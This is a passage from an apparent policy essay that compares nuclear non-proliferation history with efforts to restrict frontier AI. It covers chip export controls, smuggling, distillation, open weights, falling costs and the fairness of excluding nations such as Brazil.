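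North Korea had fewer outside suppliers and went further. It began building a reactor in secret around 1980. American intelligence spotted it in 1982, but realised only in 1984 that it was large enough to be well suited to making plutonium. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not formally tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992. The agency concluded that North Korea had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs by then.

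North Korea froze its plutonium production under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States that promised it power reactors in return. The deal collapsed, and North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) counts the case as a partial success, because inspectors exposed the violations and gave other governments grounds to respond. That is a reasonable defence of the IAEA, which has no enforcement power, but a weaker defence of the whole regime, since detection is only useful if somebody can then act on it.

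Sanctions did not stop the programme either. North Korea has been under them since 1950, and Peksen (2020), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, finds that they have had no major effect on the regime's stability or its nuclear work. Miller's theory would predict this, because a country that barely trades with the United States has little to lose from American sanctions. The same isolation had also made North Korea more likely to want a bomb.

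### Whether fewer nuclear states made the world safer

Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was useful only if more nuclear states would have made the world more dangerous. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz denied that they would in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. He argued that nuclear weapons make war between their owners less likely, because each side can see that it might lose everything. In his view, even a small arsenal would deter an attacker that could not be sure of destroying all of it. He expected new nuclear states to be cautious for the same reason as old ones, and he favoured a slow spread over a rapid spread or none.

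Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons, and organisations make mistakes. The two published their exchange as a book in 1995. Sagan argued that deterrence is stable only if states avoid preventive war while one of them is still building its arsenal, protect their weapons from surprise attack, and prevent accidents and unauthorised use. Military organisations may fail at all three because of their routines and narrow interests, especially where civilians have little control over them.

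Sagan had found worrying examples even in the United States. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to launch fighter aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped the planes on the runway.

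Waltz could answer that no such incident has led to a nuclear explosion, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But 81 years is a short record for judging rare events. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had about a 44% chance of getting through those years without one. The record rules out a very high annual risk, but it doesn't show whether the risk is tolerable or would probably end in disaster within a century or two.

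Supporters of both Sagan and Waltz can cite the 1999 war between India and Pakistan. A year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied positions near the town of Kargil. The two armies fought for about two months. Sagan's supporters can point out that nuclear weapons failed to prevent the war and may have made Pakistan bolder. Waltz's supporters can reply that the war stayed small and that India kept its troops on its own side of the line.

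Statistical work has not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Earlier research had implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Using methods better suited to such rare events, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war. Pairs in which only one state had the bomb had no more wars but more low-level conflict, apparently because states pursue wider interests once they have nuclear weapons. There have been few pairs of nuclear-armed states and very few wars between them, so a moderate pacifying effect could exist without showing up in the data.

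These studies count conflicts between states and leave out theft and accidents, which were a large part of Sagan's concern. Waltz's argument also applies only to governments that fear retaliation. Even if he was right about the bomb, his reasoning would not show that it is safe to have more developers who might lose control of an AI system, because nobody can deter an accident.

### What denial needed to work

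In the 1970s the United States opposed plans to sell reprocessing or enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in every case, either preventing exports or tightening the safeguards on them. Of the five countries, only Pakistan later built a bomb.

American diplomats used similar methods in all five cases, but the countries' circumstances differed. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence and much of their trade, so defying it could have left them less secure, even with a bomb. Pakistan had no comparable guarantee, and its main rival had just exploded a nuclear device. Khan's centrifuge designs gave it another source of technology. The United States also eased its pressure after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help.

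In Brazil, delay mattered more than dependence. The country pursued nuclear weapons under a military government, returned to civilian rule in 1985 and had given up the effort by the early 1990s. Supply controls can keep a programme unfinished until the government changes, though they can't cause that change. Such a delay would satisfy premise 3, provided the excluded state changes its mind before it catches up.

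These cases suggest that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by using several tools at once. Export controls made a bomb harder to build, inspections made cheating riskier, and security guarantees and threatened sanctions gave states reasons not to build one. Many other states never wanted a bomb, for reasons of their own. An advocate of restricting AI can cite this record as evidence that dangerous technologies need not spread to everyone who could build them. The record is much weaker support for a policy that withholds supplies from a determined rival and offers nothing in exchange.

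## Whether AI can be withheld the way nuclear materials were

Supply controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly because every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy. A frontier AI system also depends on scarce advanced chips, but anyone who obtains its weights can copy them within hours. Premise 3, that restriction can keep nations out for long enough to matter, should therefore be tested separately for each thing a nation might obtain, such as chips or weights.

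### Comparing AI with the bomb

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that AI and nuclear technology both need finite physical inputs, but argue that their differences matter more for stopping their spread. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz defends the comparison even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

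| Property | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Denying AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, far fewer to run one | Easier, while few firms can make the chips |
| Ease of copying | Nobody can copy uranium | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Much harder |
| Ease of detection | Plants, reactors and test explosions leave traces | Satellites can spot a large data center but not what it is running | Harder |
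| Civil and military use | Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium | The same model does both kinds of work | Harder |
| Ownership | States run the weapons programmes | Private firms build and sell nearly all leading models | Mostly harder |
| Threshold for possession | A known quantity of material, or a test | None that experts agree on | Harder |
| Value in daily life | None for the bomb, electricity from reactors in some 30 countries | Everyday use in offices, hospitals and schools | Harder |

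Of the inputs to AI, chips are the most like fissile material. Nvidia, an American company, takes 80–90% of the revenue from graphics chips for data centers, according to the wiki page *Compute & Hardware*, so one government can control much of the supply. Chip controls can also work despite some smuggling, because a hundred chips are far too few to train a leading model, whereas the theft of enough uranium for one bomb is already a disaster. A hundred chips may be enough to run a leading model, however, so these controls work better against training than against use.

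Weights are the least like fissile material. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). At half a byte to one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could send them abroad in three to six hours.

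Large data centers are much harder to hide. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, describes a site in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts. Epoch estimated its size partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment. But analysts can't tell from a photograph of cooling equipment whether a data center is being used to train an AI that designs weapons or to run a shopping app.

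Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They exaggerate the contrast with nuclear technology when they say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, because France reprocesses fuel for civilian reactors. Still, an inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, and no comparable measurement exists for a model's purpose.

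Private ownership makes denial harder because firms want customers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and only two built by governments. They also accuse Nvidia of repeatedly circumventing American export controls. Much of this was legal. When the government set a limit on performance, Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below it. But a few large firms are easier to regulate than thousands of small ones. The everyday value of AI can also make denial easier as well as harder, since a country that depends on a foreign supplier has something to lose by defying it.

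### Chip exports and smuggling

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. On 8 December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful American AI chip it had yet allowed into China, but still barred the much faster B300, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought buyers there might pass them on.

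Malaysia has required permits for moving American AI chips since 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) gives their value as S$16.7 million, or about US$13 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a similar seizure in October. Both shipments were headed elsewhere in Asia.

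These seizures are tiny compared with the best estimate of the traffic. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two seizures in 2026 together amount to less than 1% of this $3.2 billion gap. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers have to deceive Malaysian officials but have less to fear from Chinese ones. The gap could also arise if the two countries count goods that pass through a third port differently, and customs records of servers don't show which chips are inside.

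Epoch estimates that a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so $3 billion would buy about 75,000 chips. This conversion is crude because older chips cost less and servers contain other expensive parts. That many chips would be under 2% of the 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2025, but enough for a large training run if one developer had them all.

Restricted chips also move through routes other than Malaysia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that say they resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. Some sellers advertise restricted chips in their catalogues. An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the chips, but WireScreen also reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing, which has close ties to China's defence sector, has obtained restricted chips.

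### Rented compute

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting time in a data center in Malaysia and sending its data over the internet. Until November 2026 this was largely legal, so a developer could get much of the benefit of a chip that the United States would not let it buy.

The US government restricted such rentals on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any overseas data center that provides significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the restriction also applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries,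 so opening a branch in Singapore would not avoid it. Data centers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions.

The rule is about two weeks old, so nobody yet knows how well it works. A developer could try to rent through front companies, or split its work among many providers so that none supplies a "significant" amount. But a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which a provider is likely to notice. The provider can also cut off a customer as soon as it learns who the customer is, as with hosted access.

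### Theft and distillation

Export law does little to prevent the theft of weights, because thieves can ignore licence requirements. The AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November. Preventing theft depends mainly on the companies' own security, which can include a limit on how fast data leaves their servers.

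The history of the atomic bomb suggests that AI would be hard to withhold. The Manhattan Project kept its scientists behind fences at Los Alamos, and Soviet spies still obtained its secrets. Hatz recounts Toby Ord's conclusion that even an AI project with the same security would leak its key ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind. Stolen model weights are also ready to run, whereas the Soviets still had to mine and process uranium after stealing the bomb's secrets.

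A developer can distill an American company's model without breaking in, by opening accounts, asking the model a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. The answers are most useful if they include the model's reasoning. The copy is usually worse than the original, but its developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error that the original needed to produce good answers.

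Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic claimed in July 2026 that virtually all of China's leading developers were distilling American models. Seth quotes him as saying that Anthropic was shutting down "on the order of millions of accounts per week" for doing this. If the number is right, the company is good at finding such accounts but struggles to stop people from opening new ones. Suppliers can also hide a model's reasoning, check customers' identities or limit each account's queries, but all of these measures would inconvenience ordinary customers.

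Chhabra estimates that the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine, which implies that distillation cut it in half. Anthropic did not publish a method for this estimate, and nobody can test it by experiment, because that would mean rerunning the past two years with the accounts closed. Distillation surely helped Chinese developers, and their use of the accounts suggests they think so too, but without answers from American models they would have spent more on producing their own.

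### Published weights and research

The American government has no practical way to withhold a model that a Chinese company gives away. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If these gaps hold, when a closed American model gains a new ability in January, a model with the same ability will be available to download by May, and one that runs on a gaming computer will be available by the following January.

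This is probably slower than benchmarks suggest, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests. Companies that publish weights might also withhold a dangerous model. The export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a closer precedent than the controls on uranium. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, which they could legally ship out of the United States, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

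Research papers spread know-how in the same way, and American export rules generally exempt published research. Scientists have tried to keep a whole field secret before. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission. According to Hatz, Katja Grace's study of the campaign found that it had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it probably helped bring about stricter censorship later. AI has far more researchers than nuclear physics had then. Most of the leading ones work for companies that already keep their best methods secret, but employees still take those secrets with them when they change jobs.

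Finke points out that better algorithms would let AI improve even under a fixed limit on training compute. Chip controls therefore slow a developer without stopping it, and they slow it less if it can read about others' improvements.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top-scoring model was always American. Chinese models took four to 14 months to reach the same level, with an average of seven. Chhabra's July 2026 figure of six to nine months is similar.

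SPAR, an AI safety research programme, found that the gap varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it ranked third on one independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that its own developer published. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their four-month lag also suggests that China was closer to the frontier in 2026 than Epoch's earlier average indicated.

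None of these figures measures what the controls achieved. Epoch's series begins after October 2022, so it has no earlier period for comparison. Chinese developers might trail by several months even without the controls, because they have less money and started later. They might trail by much more if they had to rely entirely on Chinese chips.

### What China can make for itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that are much faster. Huawei's output would equal the computing power of 880,000 H100s, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's would equal that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

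Epoch reached this estimate by adding up Huawei's supplies of memory. A fast AI chip normally needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has only recently begun to make in quantity. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory and about a third to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. It expects only 240,000, or 16%, to use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei made only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on parts and chipmaking machines therefore seem to limit China more than controls on finished chips do.

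The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models. Developers have increased their training compute four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *Compute & Hardware*. If compute alone determined how good a model was, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute would be a little over two years behind. Chinese developers have more compute than Huawei can supply because they also import, smuggle and rent chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power. Distillation, published research and Chinese developers' own good engineering probably explain much of the remaining difference between the chip gap and the model gap.

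Critics argue that the controls created Huawei's market. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. By banning Nvidia's best products, the United States removed Huawei's strongest competitor and gave thousands of Chinese engineers a reason to fix that software. Huawei's output has since grown from 800,000 chips in 2025 to nearly twice as many in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some.

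Chinese companies make bolder claims. In Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, a Huawei manager says that domestic firms have largely overcome the American curbs, though Huawei has an interest in saying so. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, the controls no longer prevent large training runs on Chinese chips and only make them slower and more expensive.

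Export controls probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry, though Beijing was spending heavily on it well before 2022. How much that matters depends on when AI becomes dangerous. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, although Nvidia's advantage over China in usable memory should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If the most dangerous systems arrive before 2030, a stronger Chinese chip industry afterwards may be an acceptable result of restriction, but if they arrive in 2040, the United States may be using up its influence too early.

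Selling China older chips would reduce demand for Huawei's, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so by Epoch's count three million of them would provide more computing power than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

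### How long denial lasts

A nation that never catches up with the frontier can still eventually afford the capabilities the frontier had a few years earlier. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

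This is the cost of running a model that already exists. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that it falls more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. Training costs matter more to a nation that wants to make its own model, and they appear to fall more slowly still. The best available estimate, from Epoch AI and quoted in *Compute & Hardware*, is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months (95% confidence interval five to 14 months). This estimate is based on language models released before 2024, so it may be out of date.

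The table applies these rates to a task that costs $1 million to run and a model that costs $500 million to train. Both starting costs are illustrative.

| Cost and assumed rate | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the task, falling 13-fold a year | $1 million | $77,000 | $5,900 | $460 |
| Running the task, falling 5-fold a year | $1 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
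| Training the model, halving every 8 months | $500 million | $177 million | $63 million | $22 million |
| Training the model, halving every 14 months | $500 million | $276 million | $152 million | $84 million |

A group with $10,000 could afford the task after about 21 months at the faster rate, or just under three years at the slower one. A government with $50 million could afford to train the model after a little over two years at the central estimate, or nearly four years at the slow end. Building the data center would not add much time, since Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months.

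These delays could be longer or shorter. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached benchmark score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years, so most of the saving comes early. The cheapest model is often American, and its owner can refuse to supply an excluded country, which then has to wait for an open-weight model of the same standard. The training figures exclude cheaper chips and distillation, which would both shorten the wait. As with virology, benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to whether a model can help someone do harm.

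### What the delay is worth

Controls seem likely to delay a rival by several months if it can distil American models and build on published ones, and a poorer country by perhaps two to four years if it has to train a model from scratch. Chip controls may keep China short of compute for longer, but they have not kept its models more than about a year behind. Brazil's nuclear programme was still unfinished when a new government gave it up, but a delay of seven months is rarely long enough for such a change to happen.

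A short delay can still help if people use it to prepare. Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a virus, and vaccines and screening good enough to stop an attack would take three years to develop. If work on these defenses began immediately and careless holders got the same ability after six months, the world would be exposed for two and a half years. Controls that delayed those holders by another two years would cut this to six months. But if nobody began work on the defenses until careless holders had the ability, the world would be exposed for three years with or without the controls.

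## Whether unequal rules between nations can be fair

Even a restriction that worked would bind nations that had done nothing wrong. Premise 5 is that someone is entitled to bind them, and it could fail in three ways. The rule might be unjust because it distributes benefits and burdens unfairly. It might lack legitimacy because the nations it binds never agreed to it and have no reason to obey except fear. Or the wrong party might be choosing which nations may hold advanced AI. A rule can have one of these faults without having the others. For example, a stranger who cuts a family's cake into equal slices without being asked has divided it justly but had no authority to do so.

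Brazil is a good test case because it is a democracy that gave up a nuclear weapons programme, and its buyers now need an American licence for advanced AI chips. If Brazil would guard model weights and test its systems as carefully as any American company, the case for excluding it must be made without assuming that it is reckless or hostile.

### Nye's defence of nuclear inequality

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former US defence official, defended the NPT's division of the world in a 1985 essay, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", and a year later in his book *Nuclear Ethics*. He restated his case in a column for the Taipei Times (2005). He did not argue that five states deserve the bomb. He asked what states would accept if they judged impartially and cared about consequences. They would prefer that nobody had invented it, but if everyone now disarmed, some would cheat, and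 the successful cheats would probably be secretive dictatorships. States might therefore accept unequal possession if the holders met four conditions:

1. They keep the weapons only for self-defence.
2. They take special steps to make their use less likely.
3. They use them to help preserve every state's independence, and not to build empires.
4. They reduce their arsenals as political conditions allow.

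Nye thought the NPT came close to this. In Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable*, he adds that countries with nuclear weapons must never treat them as normal weapons, must minimise harm to innocent people and should try to rely on the weapons less over time.

His other argument is that a new nuclear state endangers its neighbours through accidents, theft and the chance that they will build bombs in response. A government might be free to accept a risk that fell only on its own people, but its neighbours are entitled to reject a risk that also falls on them.

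Nye was writing about North Korea and Iran, which were accused of breaking their commitments, so his point about cheats doesn't apply to Brazil. His point about accidents does, because careful organisations have accidents too. But the third-party argument also gives Brazil a complaint. If Brazil may not impose a risk on Americans without their agreement, American companies may not impose one on Brazilians, who would die in the same catastrophe. Nye accepted that holders have duties, and with AI those duties matter more than the exclusion because much of the danger comes from the leading developers.

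### Bull, Mazrui and "nuclear apartheid"

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, accepted some inequality between states. He thought international order depended on great powers having special rights, but only while other states recognised those rights and the great powers carried out the duties that came with them. In *Rethinking Non-Proliferation* (1975, reprinted in O'Neill and Schwartz 1987), he described growing scepticism about both the NPT and the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a 1980 essay, he asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union had become "the great irresponsibles". By Bull's standard, Brazil could accept American leadership in AI if Washington used it for everyone's safety, and could withdraw that acceptance if the main use became selling software.

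The Kenyan political scientist Ali Mazrui took a more radical position in his 1979 Reith Lectures for the BBC. He argued that African states should acquire nuclear weapons, because the great powers would agree to disarm only if the spread of the bomb frightened them enough. His proposal was certain to add danger, and he could only hope that disarmament would follow. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all built arsenals since then, and the older nuclear powers have kept theirs. Mazrui was right that the nuclear powers felt little pressure to disarm, but the spread of the bomb has not changed that.

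The Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam called the system "nuclear apartheid" for the world's non-white nations. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, takes the charge seriously but gives five replies to the argument that if some states have the bomb, others may too:

- If possessing something is wrong, other people's wrongdoing doesn't make it right.
- Decent societies restrict dangerous things, and let only licensed doctors prescribe morphine.
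- A broken norm is still a norm, just as murders do not make murder acceptable.
- A country may be worse off with a bomb, in which case it has lost nothing by going without.
- The cure for a racist world order is fairer treatment of poor countries, and bombs do not lift anyone out of poverty.

These are good replies about bombs, but most of them fail for AI. Few people think that possessing a useful model is wrong in itself. A country without one may well be worse off, and AI might help lift people out of poverty. The comparison with morphine still applies, but it supports Brazil's position. A doctor's licence is open to anyone who passes the exams, and a country that refused to license competent Brazilian doctors would be discriminating against them. The comparison therefore supports letting countries hold AI if they pass a test that is the same for all of them.

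### Consent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gets much of its legitimacy from the fact that its 191 members joined it. A member that builds a bomb breaks its own promise. Some members joined under pressure, but any of them can leave. Brazil, by contrast, never agreed to the American rules on AI chips and cannot opt out of them.

Consent is unnecessary in some cases. People may take a drunk driver's keys without asking him, and Nye's third-party argument applies to a reckless state in the same way. But Brazil is not reckless, by assumption, so the argument doesn't apply to it. A seller can also usually refuse a sale without the buyer's agreement. This justification is strongest when a supplier withholds its own goods, and weaker when the supplier is a near-monopoly such as Nvidia, whose customers have few alternatives. The United States needs a better reason to punish Malaysia for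 letting others resell chips, and a far better one to sabotage a data center that Brazil built for itself.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Researchers in Hatz's review conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. This precedent is discouraging for AI, because the United States would have to offer equal terms while it was still ahead.

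### Who chooses the holders

The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states qualified by exploding a device before 1967, not by showing caution. China, one of the five, was in the Cultural Revolution by then, and Mao's government had recently proposed to help Indonesia get nuclear weapons, according to Bass. France, already a nuclear power, complained in the 1960s that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over others, according to Dombey in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. France did not join until 1992.

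A less arbitrary rule would let only democracies hold the technology, which would include Brazil and exclude Russia. The philosopher John Rawls argued that liberal peoples needed some nuclear weapons as long as "outlaw states" existed. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, reads this as close to a conditional right for liberal democracies, and notes that Rawls left unclear whether decent but undemocratic societies would share it.

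Doyle's main objection, which draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, is that nuclear weapons weaken democratic control in the countries that own them. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so one person has to decide whether to retaliate, without the legislature. Bass agrees, and considers Donald Trump and Narendra Modi almost as unchecked in this respect as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. AI leaves more time, and a legislature could spend months deciding whether a company may train a dangerous model. But in 2026 the American companies decided for themselves when to pause and when to resume, so voters had little say even though the companies were in a democracy.

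India's case shows how holders behave when they make exceptions. India refused to join the NPT, tested nuclear weapons and in 2008 won access to civilian nuclear trade with the United States and other suppliers. Supporters called it a responsible democracy that did not spread the technology. Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the deal signalled to other states that some proliferation is acceptable, depending on who does it. Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it. It was reasonable to judge India by its conduct, but the suppliers had published no standard that Pakistan could try to meet. Brazil had given up its weapons programme and joined the treaty, and it could see that India got nuclear trade while keeping its bombs.

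### The bargain behind the NPT

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear states accepted a lesser position in return for two promises. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and information where they can. Article VI commits members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline. Scheinman (2021) notes that the American and Soviet drafts contained no disarmament obligation, and that non-nuclear states insisted on adding one. The political scientist William Walker, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the nuclear states' position under this bargain as "a temporary trust".

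The holders partly kept the promise about peaceful uses. Nuclear power has spread, and the IAEA also helps many countries use radiation in medicine and farming. But suppliers have increasingly asked buyers to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates agreed to do without both. South Korea objected in 2013 that the United States denied it both while allowing them to Japan, another close ally. According to Tannenwald, South Korean leaders found this deeply unfair. But Bass lists South Korea among the states that had broken their NPT commitments with secret nuclear work. The treaty's aims also conflict. Brown and Kaplow find that the IAEA's technical help makes proliferation more likely, so keeping the promise in full might have defeated the treaty's purpose.

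The record on disarmament is worse. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the United States and Russia made most of the cuts as the Cold War ended, and all five recognised holders have since paid to modernise their forces. In 2000 the five agreed to 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but by 2005 the United States and others no longer acknowledged them as obligations. Tannenwald also points out that no body monitors disarmament as the IAEA monitors other countries' reactors, and that the five accept inspections only voluntarily.

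Nye thought Article VI could not require prompt disarmament unless this would make the world more stable. That reading is sensible, since cutting arsenals hastily could tempt a state to attack. But it lets the nuclear states decide when conditions are right, as they have for more than half a century.

In 2017 many of the other states gave up waiting and adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Bass counts 122 states in support, none of them nuclear-armed. The treaty binds only states that join, so it has not removed any warheads. Its value is as a protest by most of the world's governments, which no longer accept the inequality as permanent.

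### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members normally meet every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference, which ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document to the members.

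Iran was one obstacle, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' unwillingness to discuss disarmament seriously. They quarrelled over each other's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deleted or weakened passages, including a call for no first use, criticism of new weapons programmes and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the bomb indefinitely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had already expired.

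A group of six non-nuclear states, including Brazil, complained that it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told those powers they were wrong to assume that other states would meet their obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) regardless of what the nuclear powers did. The legal obligations remain in force, and Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that governments still strongly support the treaty in their speeches. The next review is in 2031.

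### Why exclusion from AI costs more

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Brazil can give up nuclear weapons and keep its reactors because the two are separate objects. A frontier AI model is both dangerous and useful, so a rule that keeps it from Brazil also keeps it from Brazilian hospitals. A country without nuclear power can burn gas or build solar farms instead, but good AI has no close substitute, and a country without it may fall further behind each year in nearly every industry.

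The holders would therefore owe excluded nations much more than Article IV offered. Hosted access could provide most of it. Nuclear suppliers have tried something similar with fuel banks, which promise reactor fuel to countries that do not enrich their own. Iran's ambassador called one such plan "nuclear apartheid" too. Iran had its own reasons to say so, but a fuel bank is useful only if its suppliers keep their promise. The same is true of hosted access, as the June 2026 shutdown showed.

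Developing nations have mostly asked for the means to build and use AI, and for a say in the rules. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly called for help with AI skills and infrastructure and for a non-discriminatory business environment, in a resolution proposed by China and adopted by consensus. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and fair access for poorer countries. China published an action plan the same month and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

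In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027, and its subjects include open-source models and gaps in capacity between countries. Every UN member can take part, so Brazil could object to a restriction there but would have no power to block it.

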